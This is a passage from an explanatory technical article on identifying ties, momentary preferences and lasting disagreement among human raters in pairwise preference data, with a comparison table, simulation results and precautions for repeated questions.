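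- τ measures lasting disagreement. It is the variance across raters of each rater's own expected balance between the two responses.
- α is the probability that a rater would have declined to choose, given the option.

Saravanan and colleagues assume that a rater who would have declined to choose tosses a fair coin instead. Anonymous forced choices then determine μ, but not the share of hidden ties (α) or the amount of lasting disagreement (τ). They prove that any values with α ≤ 1 − |μ| and τ ≤ 1 − α − μ² fit the same data. If 70% of answers favour the first response, for example, μ is 0.4 and hidden ties could make up between 0 and 60% of the answers. Lasting disagreement could be between 0 and 0.84 if there are no ties, or between 0 and 0.24 if ties make up 60%.

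Asking raters the same question more than once identifies τ. Two different raters disagree more often than one rater disagrees with herself, and the difference between the two rates is exactly τ/2. For the camps with a gap of 2, the rates are 50% and 21%, so τ = 0.58. Repeated questions can't identify α, because someone who sees a tie and tosses a coin gives the same distribution of answers as someone whose preference changes at random from moment to moment. Letting raters decline to choose identifies α but not τ.

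The table compares three populations that produce the same anonymous answers. The first three columns of figures describe forced choices, and the last shows what happens when raters can decline.

| Population | Choose a over b | Same rater gives the same answer twice | Rank b in the middle of a, b and c | Decline to choose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two opposite camps | 50% | 79% | 77% | 0% |
| Momentary preferences only | 50% | 50% | 33% | 0% |
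| Ties only | 50% | 50% | 33% | 100% |

Saravanan and colleagues tested whether a developer could choose the right response to disagreement: average it out if it is momentary, personalise the model if it is lasting, or ask further questions if it comes from ties. In their simulations, repeating questions did not by itself separate ties from momentary preferences, and letting raters decline to choose did not by itself separate lasting differences from momentary ones. Only the two together reliably identified all three cases. The simulations used 512 single answers per question and at most 64 answers of each richer kind. Their theorem would require far more, about 36,000 single answers and 9,000 repeated pairs, to guarantee a correct decision on one such question with 95% probability. The simulated raters followed the model exactly, so the experiment confirms the mathematics but provides no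 evidence about real raters.

Even a large τ doesn't prove that raters want different things. One rater may take "better" to mean "more accurate" and another "easier to read", even though both value accuracy and clarity equally.

### Which answers to collect, and whether repeats are independent

A developer who wants to recover types should record a pseudonymous identifier with each answer and repeat some questions, asking some raters at least three times, because two answers can reveal a split without showing which response has the higher average reward. Letting raters decline to choose would separate ties from preferences, and having them rank three or more responses would help where identifiers are impossible. Identifiers alone may not be enough on a site like LM Arena, where users average fewer than three votes. The developer would then also need to assume how a rater's preferences relate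 across prompts.

The main objection to relying on repeats is that a person's answers to the same question may not be independent. A rater may remember the first answer and repeat it to seem consistent. If 58% of indifferent raters did this and the rest tossed a coin again, the two answers would agree 79% of the time, the same rate as in the two camps. Tie-breaking habits have a similar effect. If half the raters break ties by choosing the response on the left and half by choosing the one on the right, they appear to have lasting and opposite preferences.

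Shirali and colleagues, Aiyer and Shao, and Saravanan and colleagues all test their methods on simulated answers, so their experiments don't show how serious this problem is. Two simple precautions are to swap the positions of the responses, which exposes a habit of choosing the left one, and to leave weeks between repeats, which makes it harder to remember an answer. Asking different questions about the same preference avoids repeating a question, but we then have to assume that the questions do measure the same preference.

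Three repeats also allow a partial test for raters who tend to copy their previous answer, the same test that revealed commuters' habits. Such raters produce the sequence a–b–a less often than a–a–b. The test can't detect raters who choose at random the first time and then always repeat that answer, because their records look exactly like those of raters who had a firm preference from the start.
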